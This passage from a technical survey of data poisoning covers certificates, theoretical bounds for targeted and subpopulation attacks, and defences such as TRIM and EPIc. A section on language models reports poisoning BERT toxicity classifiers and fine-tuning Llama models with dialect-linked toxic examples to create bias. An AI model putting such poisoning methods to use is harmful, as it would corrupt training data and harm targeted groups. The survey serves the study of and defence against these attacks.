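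This raised the accuracy of the vote to about 80% for label flips, 76% for edge edits and 67% for both together. The default settings use 80 parts for labels and 800 for edges, so the certificates can cover at most 40 flips or 400 edge edits. On the smaller networks, certifying against label flips and edge edits together limits the number of parts to around ten, and hardly any prediction then survives a single edit. The method also relies on linked papers usually having the same subject.

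### Using knowledge of the model

The voting certificate uses no information about how the models work, so it must assume that one edit can turn a vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) use each model's robustness to certify predictions against more flips. Suppose every model in the lender's vote of 31 to 19 needs at least four flips in its part before its vote changes. The adversary then needs at least 24 flips, instead of six, to turn the required six votes. The improvement is largest when there are few parts.

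Gosch and colleagues also give the first exact label-flip certificate for neural networks that runs in polynomial time and scales to common image datasets. It applies to idealised networks of infinite width, for which training reduces to a simpler problem. They add that scaling it up reduces accuracy somewhat. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* gives exact answers for ordinary training procedures, assuming the training examples are processed in a fixed order.

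Decision trees allow a single proof that covers all the datasets together. Drews and colleagues assume that an attacker contributed up to n of the examples, and ask whether removing any n or fewer would change the prediction. In their example with 13 numbers coloured white or black, the best split separates the numbers up to 10 from the rest. Seven of the numbers up to 10 are white and two are black, so the tree classifies the number 5 as white with probability 7/9. If any two or fewer examples are deleted, the best split stays the same and the probability stays between 5/7 and 1, so the prediction is white for all 92 possible datasets.

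Their tool, Antidote, carries such ranges through each step of training. In 90 seconds it proved that the prediction for one handwritten 7 stays the same after the removal of any set of up to 192 of the 13,007 training images, which covers about 10⁴³² possible datasets. Because the ranges can be wider than the values that actually occur, Antidote fails to certify some robust predictions, but it never certifies one that the removals could change.

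### The fewest flips for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and predicts from the sign of the sum. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest label flips that let some linear classifier fit every training label and give the target the label the adversary wants. This number equals the fewest errors on the original training labels made by any linear classifier that gives the target that label.

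With one feature, such as income, a computer can try every cut-off. With many features, deciding whether the number lies below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Gupta and colleagues prove this by a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every line touches a chosen point.

The idea of the reduction is easiest to follow for classifiers without a constant term.

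1. Give each point of the network its own feature, and add one extra feature.
2. Turn each point into an example with the value 1 for its own feature and the label −1.
3. Turn each line into an example with the value 1 for both of its endpoints and for the extra feature, and with the label +1.
4. Let the target have the value 1 for the extra feature alone, and let −1 be the label the adversary wants for it.

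For the target to get the label −1, the extra weight must be negative. If the labels of a line and both its endpoints stay the same, the two endpoint weights must also be negative. The line's total is then negative, which contradicts its label of +1, so at least one of the three labels has to change. Flipping a line's own label is never better than flipping an endpoint's, so the attack that changes the fewest labels flips those of a smallest vertex cover, which takes two flips in a triangle.

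Gupta and colleagues therefore compute bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, solve the problem exactly on each and add up the results. A classifier that fits the whole set after r flips also fits each part after the flips that fall there, so the sum can't exceed r. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the desired label, train a classifier and count its errors on the original data, since flipping the labels of the misclassified examples makes the classifier fit perfectly.

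| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Desired label after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Film reviews (word-based features) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loan applicants | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are far apart, and for most people in the census data the lower bound is zero. The last column shows how often an actual learner gave the target the desired label after the flips in the upper bound. This rate can be low because other classifiers may fit the altered labels equally well.

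This number also differs from the robustness radius of a learner that tolerates training errors. In the earlier file of 501 repaid loans and 500 defaults, one flip makes ERM refuse everyone. By the definition of Gupta and colleagues, the number is 501, because every repaid loan contradicts a rule that refuses everyone. On the film reviews, a competing method that uses the learner's loss function selected an average of 67 labels to flip, and the attack worked 61% of the time after retraining. The lower bound therefore certifies robustness only for learners that fit all their training labels.

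### Deletions that overturn a regression

The same definition of a radius applies to any conclusion drawn from data, such as the sign of a regression coefficient. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, estimate how few deletions would overturn such a conclusion. They calculate each observation's influence, the rate at which the coefficient changes as that observation's weight changes. The effect of a small set of deletions is approximately the sum of the influences, so they can sort the observations by influence instead of searching every subset. Refitting without the selected observations shows whether the conclusion actually changes. If it does, the number of observations removed is an upper bound on the radius.

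They applied this method to published studies in economics. In a trial of microcredit in Mexico with more than 16,000 households, removing a single household changed the sign of the estimated effect on profits. Removing less than 1% of the data changed several other results. Huang and colleagues used the same approach to test Chatbot Arena rankings.

Statistical significance doesn't protect against this kind of fragility. Suppose a million people have normally distributed outcomes with an average 0.02 standard deviations above zero. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors from zero. Yet removing the 1% of people with the highest outcomes lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, making it negative. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, but the share of people whose removal reverses the sign stays about the same.

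## Adversaries who know the test point

A certificate protects one prediction, but a lender may also want to know what share of its applicants an adversary could harm. That share is larger if the adversary knows who the applicant is before editing the data.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define this kind of attack. The adversary sees the clean dataset S and a test example (x, y), an independent draw from D. It then replaces, relabels, inserts or removes a limited number of examples. With up to ηn replacements, the error of a learner A is

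Pr[A(S′) mislabels x for at least one S′ within ηn replacements of S],

where the probability is over both S and the test example. An untargeted adversary has to settle on one S′ for all test examples, while a targeted one can use a different S′ for each.

Suppose a lender fits a cut-off rule to 10,000 records and the adversary may flip 100 labels, so η = 1%. The 199 records just above the true cut-off were all repaid, and the adversary relabels the 100 with the highest incomes as defaults. The true cut-off now makes 100 errors, while a cut-off just above all 199 records makes only 99, so ERM chooses the higher one and wrongly refuses about 2% of applicants. The reverse attack lowers the cut-off and wrongly approves about 2%. No single dataset does both, because the learned cut-off can't be both too high and too low. An adversary who knows the applicant can choose the attack that gets that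 applicant wrong, so about 4% of applicants are at risk, although no trained rule has an error above about 2%.

Gao and colleagues prove that, in the realisable case, every PAC-learnable class stays learnable as long as the number of edits grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the adversary cannot see the learner's random choices, training on a small random subsample is enough. For example, suppose the adversary makes 7,700 edits to the lender's file of 60 million records. The lender can draw 88 records at random, enough to learn a cut-off rule with at most 5% error at 97.5% confidence. The chance that any of the 88 was edited is about 1.1%. If the adversary edits 1% of the file instead, that chance is 59%, regardless of the file's size.

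In experiments with nearest-neighbour rules, logistic regression and neural networks, Gao and colleagues found that models with high ordinary accuracy could be more vulnerable to targeted attacks. They suggest that complex models fit the training data more closely, which makes it easier for an attacker to change their prediction at one chosen point. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not reduce this vulnerability.

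### The realisable case

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) show in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, for a fixed η, the lowest achievable error is on the order of dη, where d is the VC dimension. The best average error against an untargeted adversary is a small multiple of η for any hypothesis class, so the factor d comes from the adversary knowing the target.

An example with occupations shows where the factor comes from. Suppose 100 rare occupations each make up 0.5% of applicants, and any subset of them may be good risks. A file of 10,000 records has about 50 for each rare occupation. With 100 flips, an untargeted adversary can relabel 26 of the 50 records in each of three occupations, so a learner that follows the majority label misclassifies about 1.5% of applicants. A targeted adversary can use all its flips on the applicant's own occupation, so the half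 of applicants who have rare occupations are all at risk.

Distrusting the records does not help, because the adversary can make all 50 show repayment or all 50 show default, so they carry no information about the truth. Any learner is then wrong about at least half of these applicants on average, or 25% of all applicants. Hanneke and colleagues extend this argument to prove a lower bound of min{dη/32, 1/100} for every class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. The adversary in the proof only flips labels, and the bound also holds for randomised learners.

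Their upper bound comes from a partition vote with about 7ηn parts of about 1/(7η) examples each. The learner trains a rule on each part with the one-inclusion graph algorithm, whose expected error on k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1).

Each rule therefore has an expected error of at most 7dη on clean data. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the rules are wrong about a random test point is at most six times that, or 42dη. At every other test point, fewer than a sixth of the rules are wrong before the attack. The adversary can reach at most a sixth of the parts, so fewer than a third of the votes are wrong after any attack, and the majority is right.

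If an adversary makes 100 edits to a file of a million records, η is 0.01%. For rectangles over income and debt (d = 4), the method then trains 700 rules on about 1,430 records each and guarantees an error of at most 1.68%. The general lower bound is 0.00125%, which is less than the 2η = 0.02% that an untargeted adversary can already force on a deterministic learner. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and finding the right ones is an open problem.

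A majority vote of rectangles is usually not a rectangle. For linear classifiers, Hanneke and colleagues also give a method that returns a single linear rule, which agrees with the vote wherever the majority is large enough. The bound for this rule grows with d³ instead of d. With two features, it rises from 126η to 540η. Nobody has shown whether using a single rule must weaken the guarantee this much.

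### The agnostic case

Targeted attacks are much stronger in the agnostic setting. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records of people with the same income, each of whom had a 50% chance of repaying. Without corruption, every prediction method is wrong half of the time. Now suppose the learner predicts the majority outcome and the adversary can flip 100 labels. The number of repaid records has a standard deviation of 50, so it is rarely more than 100 away from 5,000. The adversary can therefore almost always make the majority the opposite of what the next applicant will do, and the learner is wrong about 98% of the time.

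Every deterministic learner has this weakness. As the true share of repayers rises from 0 to 1, the learner has to switch its prediction somewhere, and near that point about √n edits are enough to control the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner with an error of at most C·OPT plus a term of order dη, where OPT is the error of the best rule in the class and C is a constant. They prove that C must be at least 2, so the guarantee is useful when OPT is small but not when OPT is 50%, where the bound is at least 100%.

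A randomised learner can do much better on the same 10,000 records by drawing 101 of them at random and predicting their majority outcome. After 100 flips, the share of records with the applicant's true outcome falls from 50% to 49%. The 101 records include about one flipped label, which matters only if the count is nearly tied, so the error rises from 50% to about 58%. A larger subsample would be easier to manipulate, but a smaller one would more often get the majority wrong by chance.

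Chornomaz and colleagues proved in 2025 that the best achievable excess error, the error beyond OPT, is on the order of √(dη) up to logarithmic factors. For the lower bound with a single input, let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts repayment when a share p of the records show it. F must be near 0 at p = 40% and near 1 at p = 60%, or the learner would have a large excess error on clean data. If F rises from 5% to 95% over that range, it rises by at least 9 percentage points within some stretch of 2 points. Suppose the true share lies in the middle of that stretch and η = 1%. The adversary can then lower the apparent share by one point if the applicant will repay and raise it by one point otherwise. This adds at least half the rise, or 4.5 points, to the error.

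With d separate inputs, the adversary concentrates its edits on the target's input, which has only about n/d records. This lets it corrupt a fraction dη of those records, which gives an excess error of order √(dη). Collecting more data does not remove this error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

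For the upper bound with a finite class of M rules, their learner picks a rule h with probability proportional to

e^(−t·L(h)), with t = √(ln M/η),

where L(h) is the error of h on the training set. Editing a fraction η of the records changes L(h) by at most η, so it changes the probability of any rule by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A higher t favours accurate rules more strongly but makes the choice easier to manipulate. The same rule for choosing at random is known in differential privacy as the exponential mechanism.

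If the class is infinite, the learner first draws a small subsample and keeps one rule for each way the class can label the subsample. For the rectangles, with d = 4 and η = 0.01%, the subsample has 100 records, drawn from half of the million records. The probability that it includes any of the adversary's 100 edits is at most 2%.

| Adversary and setting | Order of the best error | Rectangles, η = 0.01% |
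|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, realisable, deterministic hypothesis | 2η | 0.02% |
| Targeted, realisable | dη | 0.04% |
| Targeted, agnostic (excess error) | √(dη) | 2% |

The last two values omit large constants. The explicit upper bound for the agnostic case exceeds 100% unless dη is below about four in a million, and here dη is 400 in a million. The rates still indicate scale. Without corruption, the corresponding errors for n examples are on the order of d/n and √(d/n), so under a targeted attack, training on a file of any size gives roughly the same error as training on 1/η clean examples, or 10,000 in this case.

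### When the adversary sees the random bits

An adversary who knows which 101 records the lender will draw can flip the labels of just those records, so the subsample offers no protection. Chornomaz and colleagues show that a learner can avoid this by using its randomness differently. For each applicant, it computes the probability q that the original randomised learner would predict repayment. It draws a single number r between 0 and 1 and predicts repayment if r is at most q.

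Suppose the applicant will repay, and the adversary can lower q from 50% to 42%. The attack succeeds only if r is above 42%, which happens 58% of the time, whether or not the adversary knows r. An adversary who knows r can tell in advance whether the attack will work, but cannot make it work more often. The construction applies to every learner, so the optimal rates are the same whether the randomness is public or private.

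Once r is fixed, the new learner is deterministic and would fail almost every time if the population had a particular share of repayers. But the population does not depend on r, so it would have that share only by coincidence.

### Insertions with correct labels

Some adversaries cannot falsify labels. For example, a borrower who repays a loan adds a true record to the file, even if they took out the loan only to influence a later decision. In *Robust Learning under Clean-Label Attack* (2021), Blum, Hanneke and colleagues study an adversary who knows the test point and may insert any number of examples, as long as each is correctly labeled. The examples can have any features, so they need not resemble draws from D.

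An adversary can cause errors even by adding only true records. Suppose the true cut-off is 52 and the lender has its original ten records, with a default at 50 and a repayment at 60. The midpoint rule sets the cut-off at 55 and correctly approves an applicant with income 55.4. If the adversary adds a true record of a default at 51, the cut-off moves to 55.5 and the lender wrongly refuses the same applicant.

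The damage is limited in this case. However many true records the adversary inserts, a cut-off that makes no training errors stays between 50 and 60, so the adversary can't change the decisions about applicants outside that range. The lender can also use a better tie-breaking rule, which places the cut-off at the lowest income among borrowers who repaid. An additional true repayment can then only move the cut-off closer to 52, and an additional true default doesn't move it. With richer classes of rules, the rules that fit all the clean records may disagree about many more applicants, so fitting the records gives less protection.

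### Certifying that a prediction is right

A stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a lender that approves everyone makes stable predictions, but some of them are wrong. *Robustly-Reliable Learners under Poisoning Attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies the harder task of certifying that a prediction is correct when the adversary knows the test point.

In the realisable case, where the true rule belongs to the class, counting errors can guarantee that a prediction is correct. If the adversary corrupted at most k records, the true rule makes at most k errors on the file. So if all rules in the class with at most k errors agree about an applicant, their shared prediction must be right.

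On the lender's ten records, any cut-off that refuses an applicant with income 100 makes five errors, so approval is correct if the adversary corrupted at most four records. The lender cannot guarantee the decision for an applicant with income 58, because cut-offs of 57 and 59 both fit all ten records, but the first approves this applicant and the second refuses.

A guarantee that a prediction is correct does not imply that it is stable, or vice versa. ERM's approval at income 100 would still be correct if four records had already been corrupted, but three further flips would change it. The guarantee of correctness also depends on the realisable assumption. If borrowers with equal incomes behave differently, even the best cut-off makes errors on clean records, so the error count can no longer be used to infer how many records the adversary changed.

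### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The rates above apply to whole classes, but within one task some test points are easier than others, as handwritten 1s are usually easier to recognise than 8s. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a separate limit for each test point x₀. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the most likely label of x₀ with a set probability, such as 75%. They conjecture that, for a training set of size N, an adversary who knows D can reduce any learner to chance at x₀ by inserting and deleting on the order of N/n examples in expectation.

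The conjecture excludes learners that have the answer built in, since they would need no data. The intuition behind the conjecture is that once the adversary controls one example in n, a typical sample of n examples contains a poisoned one.

Wang and colleagues prove matching bounds for two simple tasks. If the inputs already form k clusters and the learner only has to match clusters to k labels, it needs on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning a fraction of order 1/k of the training data defeats it. If the learner must memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs one by one, the same bounds hold with m in place of k. For k classes with normally distributed features, they show that a learner needs at least on the order of k/Δ examples and that poisoning a fraction of order Δ/k is enough to defeat it, where Δ measures how much closer x₀ is to its own class than to the next closest.

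A more general argument uses total variation distance. Suppose two populations are at distance δ and the correct predictions at x₀ differ between them. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, and an adversary can make a sample of size N from one look like a sample from the other by replacing δN examples on average.

This argument does not prove the conjecture, because telling two populations apart can take far more than 1/δ examples. If 51% of people at some income repay, a learner needs about 1,140 records to predict the majority outcome with 75% probability. For a file of a million records, N/n is then about 880, and overturning the majority in the whole file takes about 10,000 flips, or 11 times N/n. If 50.1% repay, N/n is about 9 and the adversary needs about 1,000 flips, which is more than 100 times N/n. So with noisy labels, the conjecture cannot hold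 with the same constant for every task.

Where the conjecture holds, partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor. If each part has n examples and the correct label wins by a clear margin, the vote stays correct after on the order of N/n edits. In the noisy example, however, a vote of 880 parts with 75% for the right label tolerates only about 220 edits, far fewer than a plain majority vote over all the records does.

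The practical advice is to find base learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tried this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the base learners reached the same accuracy with half as much data, and the vote could withstand roughly twice as many edits. On a collection of German traffic signs, they needed a quarter to a third of the data, and the vote could withstand more than three times as many edits.

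### One attack on many test points

A limit for single test points is a poor guide to the overall damage one corrupted dataset can do. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, argue that adding up the limits for separate test points overstates the power of an untargeted attack. Edits that change one prediction may have no effect on another, or may even make it harder to change, as with the two opposite shifts of the cut-off. The conjecture also allows the adversary to delete examples, and one who can only insert them may be much weaker.

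Suya and colleagues illustrate the gap with CIFAR-10. A partition vote with 500 parts has a certified accuracy of 0% when the adversary controls 0.5% of the data. The best untargeted attack they cite uses 3% poison and lowers an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The certified accuracy has to be zero, because 0.5% of 50,000 images is 250 and no vote among 500 models can withstand 250 changed votes. Stronger attacks may also exist, though Suya and colleagues think one is unlikely to reduce accuracy to zero with so little poison.

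Another of their experiments shows that the damage can depend on more than n. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and inserted 3% poison. The error rose by 2.2 percentage points when the poisoned images had to keep their pixel values between 0 and 1, and by 4.4 points when the values could go up to 3. The clean data, and therefore n, were the same in both cases.

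## Poisoning aimed at one group

Jagielski and colleagues use the term "subpopulation attack" for an attack on a whole group, such as all applicants from one district. These attacks range from an attack on one known point, when the group contains only that point, to an attack on overall accuracy, when the group is the whole population.

Let C be the group, A the learner, S the clean dataset and S′ the dataset after the attack. The target damage is the rise in error inside the group:

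Pr[A(S′) mislabels x | x in C] − Pr[A(S) mislabels x | x in C].

The collateral damage is the same difference for x outside C, and the adversary wants to keep it near zero. Jagielski and colleagues measure both on new test examples, so an attack counts as successful only if it works on group members the adversary has never seen.

If a share p of the population belongs to C, the overall error rises by

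p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage.

A classifier can lose almost all its accuracy on a small group while its overall accuracy barely changes. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), flipping 48 training labels (0.5% of the total) made an acoustic vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Trucks were about 3% of the data, so the expected loss in overall accuracy was at most 2.9 percentage points, less than the variation between training runs. The measured overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the labels were flipped.

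### Choosing a group and poisoning it

The adversary can only insert examples. It has its own sample instead of the training set, and in most of the experiments it knows what type of model the developer will train.

An attacker can define the group by recorded features, such as an age bracket combined with a race, or it can train a model on its own sample and look for clusters of examples with similar internal representations. Clusters require no annotations and are usually easier to attack, because the model already treats their members alike. They only loosely match categories that people would recognise. For example, one cluster of face photographs contained mostly older white men.

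The adversary then adds mislabeled examples from the group to the training set. Jagielski and colleagues call this label flipping, but the genuine examples stay in the set, so each poisoned example is an insertion.

They divided the data into 100 clusters and reported results for the most affected ones. Adding 126 images to 25,000 training images from CIFAR-10 produced an error of 74% on one cluster. They also trained models to predict gender from the face photographs in UTKFace, where adding 29 images to 7,000 raised the error on one cluster by 50 percentage points. Collateral damage averaged 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on UTKFace for the five most affected clusters.

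These figures describe the worst of about 100 clusters. Target damage averaged 52 points across the ten worst-hit CIFAR-10 clusters when the adversary added as many images as each cluster already had. A cluster with 29 training faces would have only about 25 test faces, so the estimate for any one cluster is rough. Target damage on CIFAR-10 fell to about 16 points when the adversary used a different type of network from the developer's to find its clusters.

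### Defences that remove suspicious examples

Jagielski and colleagues tested several defences that try to find and delete poisoned examples. One of these, TRIM, repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples it fits worst (those with the highest loss). They gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned examples, which a real developer would not know. For one UTKFace cluster, TRIM lowered the target damage from 48 points to −2, but for another the damage rose from 24 to 26.

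TRIM can fail, as a small artificial dataset shows. The dataset has three clusters of 20 points each, and the adversary adds 30 mislabelled points to one of them. The poisoned points outnumber the genuine ones in that cluster, so the model learns the false label. The genuine points then have the highest loss, and TRIM deletes them.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures are defences against backdoors that look for training examples with unusual internal representations. They did little to reduce the damage, even when they detected the poisoned examples.

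| Data | Defence | Poison found | Training data removed | Target damage before | Target damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| UTKFace | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

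Deleting unusual examples can also hurt rare groups whose data is genuine. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested a newer defence called EPIc, which removes examples whose gradients are unlike those of the others. EPIc removed almost all the poison, but also most of the genuine examples from the smallest group. On a collection of celebrity photographs with a backdoor attack, accuracy on the worst-off group was 40.5% with EPIc, and 54.8% when the researchers stopped it from removing the rare groups.

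The opposite policy can give poison more influence. Just Train Twice is a method for helping rare groups when nobody has recorded who belongs to them. It trains one model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. On bird photographs, it gave extra weight to 94.6% of the genuine examples in the smallest group and to 98.2% of the poison from a subpopulation attack. The attack lowered accuracy on its target group by 31.4%, compared with 0.8% when the researchers kept the poison from getting extra weight. The same attack had almost no effect under EPIc, but this is little evidence that EPIc protects against it, because the attack was already so weak without the extra weight.

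Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, mislabelled copies of the easiest group's examples probably have a higher loss than any genuine group's examples. In that case, a method that upweights every example above some loss cannot upweight the rare groups without upweighting the poison too. The result does not rule out discarding only the examples with the very highest losses, which is what TRIM attempts.

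### Learners that decide group by group

Jagielski and colleagues prove that some learners cannot avoid subpopulation attacks. They assume that the population consists of k separate groups, and that the learner knows which group each example belongs to and gives all members of a group the same label. The learner is locally dependent, or local, if it chooses each group's label using only the labels in that group. It picks the label that makes the fewest errors there. For any dataset of n examples, an adversary can change the learner's decision for some group by inserting at most n/k examples.

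With n examples in k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples. The adversary copies every example in that group and gives each copy the opposite label. Suppose the lender has 1,000 loan records from five branches, and the smallest branch has 120 records, all showing repayment. After the adversary adds 120 false defaults, half of that branch's records show repayment and half show default. The learner cannot distinguish the genuine half from the false one, and it does not use the other branches' records.

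This attack only produces a tie, so the adversary needs one more false default to be sure of changing the decision. It needs fewer if the genuine records already include some defaults. With 80 repaid loans and 40 defaults, 41 false defaults are enough.

A second part of the theorem covers groups of unequal size. If the smallest group makes up a share p of the population, fewer than 2pn insertions are enough with probability at least 1 − e^(−pn/2). The exponent seems to be a mistake, since the standard form of the inequality used in the proof gives pn/3. With pn/3, the guaranteed probability for n = 1,000 and p = 1% falls from 99.3% to 96.4%, although an exact calculation still gives more than 99%.

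Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman, who showed that nearest-neighbour rules, mixture models (which treat the data as a blend of clusters) and linear models with very many parameters are all local. Feldman suggested that neural networks are local too.

The lender's cut-off rule is not local. On the original ten records, a learner that fitted each income separately would refuse an applicant with income 80 after two false defaults at that income. ERM over cut-offs needs four, because a cut-off above 80 misclassifies the genuine repayments at 60, 70 and 80, so three false defaults only produce a tie. Neural networks seem to fall between these two learners. Even when Jagielski and colleagues added two false examples for every genuine one, no group's accuracy fell to zero.

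The theorem also requires the learner to choose one label for each group. A randomised hypothesis could toss a coin for each applicant at the evenly split branch and mislabel only half of them. The learner must also work from the corrupted file alone. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a carefully annotated validation set might reveal an attack if the developer knows which groups to check.

The result is less alarming than it first appears, because n/k insertions, though a small share of the whole file, leave about half of the branch's records false. No learner, local or not, could reliably recover the truth from such records without information from elsewhere.

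### Why some groups are harder to attack

The cut-off rule also shows why groups differ. To make ERM refuse an applicant, the adversary needs two false defaults at income 60, four at income 80 and six at income 100. The best cut-offs that refuse these incomes make one, three and five errors on the clean records, so in each case the adversary needs one more insertion than the number of errors.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar relationship for linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets and attacked 12,317 clusters. For each cluster, they recorded the fewest insertions that made the model misclassify at least half the cluster.

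Almost every cluster was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but the difficulty varied widely between clusters when the classes were well separated. In one well-separated dataset, the number of insertions needed ranged from just over 5% to just under 36% of the training set, depending on the cluster.

The loss gap best predicted how hard a cluster was to attack. To calculate it, Rose and colleagues looked for a model that misclassified the cluster but otherwise fitted the clean data well, and measured how much higher its loss was than the clean model's. The gap is larger when changing the predictions for the cluster contradicts more of the clean data outside it, which makes the attack harder. The cluster's size, the clean model's accuracy on it and the clean model's loss on it were all poor predictors. The loss gap also predicted difficulty for 2,736 demographic groups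 in census data.

This correlation is partly a consequence of the method. The attack steers training towards a model chosen in advance, and Rose and colleagues chose models for their low loss on clean data. For one cluster, the attack needed 87 insertions with a good choice of model and 647 with a poor one. The recorded difficulties are therefore upper bounds, and a better attack might change the ranking.

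Attack success also varies widely between individual targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 attacks on CIFAR-10 images of planes, with eight trials each. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

### Language models

In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. In 1,626 experiments on tables, images and text, they flipped existing labels instead of inserting examples. For text, they trained four versions of the language model BERT to recognise toxic internet comments, using about 269,000 training comments. When they flipped two-thirds of a group's labels, average target damage was 45% higher for the largest version than for the smallest.

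The versions of BERT differed most on medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments labelled as relating to Buddhists, target damage was 2 points for the smallest version and 82 points for one of the larger ones. Damage was heavy for all versions in groups with thousands of comments, and averaged only 4 points in the smallest groups.

This result differs from the theorem for local learners, in which the smallest group is the easiest to attack, apparently because BERT was not acting as a local learner. A local learner would have adopted the false label in every group, since two-thirds of the labels were false. The resistance of the smallest groups suggests that BERT relied on comments from outside them. Gupta and colleagues define a looser kind of local learner, whose predictions may vary somewhat within a group, but they prove their version of the theorem only for strictly local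 ones.

Poisoning can also make models that generate text treat groups differently. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in African American Vernacular English, each paired with a toxic answer. After fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, a model with one billion parameters had a toxicity score of 66.1 for prompts in that dialect and 7.4 for the same prompts in Standard American English. After fine-tuning on clean data alone, the scores were 0.6 and 0.3.

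Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their results are too erratic to support this. For the dialect prompts, their model with three billion parameters scored 16.6 with 50 poisoned examples but 2.4 with 200, which is lower than the 5.3 it scored with none.

### Poison inside the group and poison outside it

In most of these attacks, the poisoned examples belong to the target group. But corrupted records about other people can also harm a group. Four false defaults at income 80 make ERM refuse applicants with incomes of 60 and 70 as well, although the records at those incomes are unchanged.

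Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found this kind of spillover in a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They relabelled X-rays with pneumonia as healthy in one demographic group at a time, and scored each group by how quickly its rate of missed cases diverged from the overall rate as they flipped more labels. When they flipped labels for males aged 0 to 20, that group scored 3.16 and females of the same age scored 2.45. When they flipped labels for the young females instead, the males were still affected more, scoring 1.99 against −0.18 for the females. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge, however, that scores for small groups are unreliable.

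Whether the damage stays inside a group depends partly on how well the model can recognise its members. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, write the probability of a label y for an image x in the training data as

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, a) · P(a | x), summed over all groups a.

If the image reveals the patient's group, P(a | x) is close to 1 for that group and close to 0 for the others. The model can then learn the false labels for one group and the correct labels for the rest. If the image contains no information about the group, the model has to use the same average for everyone, so the false labels affect its predictions for all groups.

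They tested this by mislabelling 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, for eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic. Where a classifier could not easily tell the groups apart, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group, because the correct labels outweighed the false ones. Where the groups were easy to tell apart, as with men and women in chest X-rays, accuracy fell mainly in the mislabelled group. In one of the chest X-ray datasets, it also fell significantly for the other sex. Jones and colleagues suggest that the model had learned separate rules for the two groups and so had less data for learning each set.

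Multigroup robustness aims to limit the harm to a group when all the corruption is outside it. The group's own records are then still correct, so a learner can check its predictions against them. A learner trained only on those records would also be immune to outside poison, but it would have little data for small groups, and overlapping groups could require different predictions for the same person. It would also have no protection against poison inside the group, which can make the group's records uninformative. No algorithm can restore them once that happens.

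## Multigroup robustness: a bound that counts only the corruption inside a group

The lender that could only approve or refuse everyone reversed all its decisions after a single flip, because its file was almost evenly split. In the original example of Hu and colleagues, half of all inputs have the label 0 and half the label 1, but a random sample is rarely so close to a tie that one flip changes the outcome. In a sample of 1,000, the number of 1s is typically about 13 away from 500, so about 13 flips reverse the prediction for everyone. In a sample of a million, about 400 flips (0.04% of the data) are enough, and all of them can be in one small group.

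Allowing predictions between 0 and 1 makes the jump smaller but doesn't confine it to the corrupted group. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 loans, half of them repaid, and predicts the overall share of repaid loans for every applicant. If an adversary relabels 100 defaults in one district as repayments, the prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in every district.

### The definition

Under multigroup robustness, a group's average prediction can move only as far as the changes to that group's own records allow, plus a small slack. A predictor p gives each input x a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability of repayment. Let pos_C(S) be the number of examples in S that lie in group C and have the label 1, and let μ(x) and μ′(x) again count the examples with features x in S and S′. The distance for group C is

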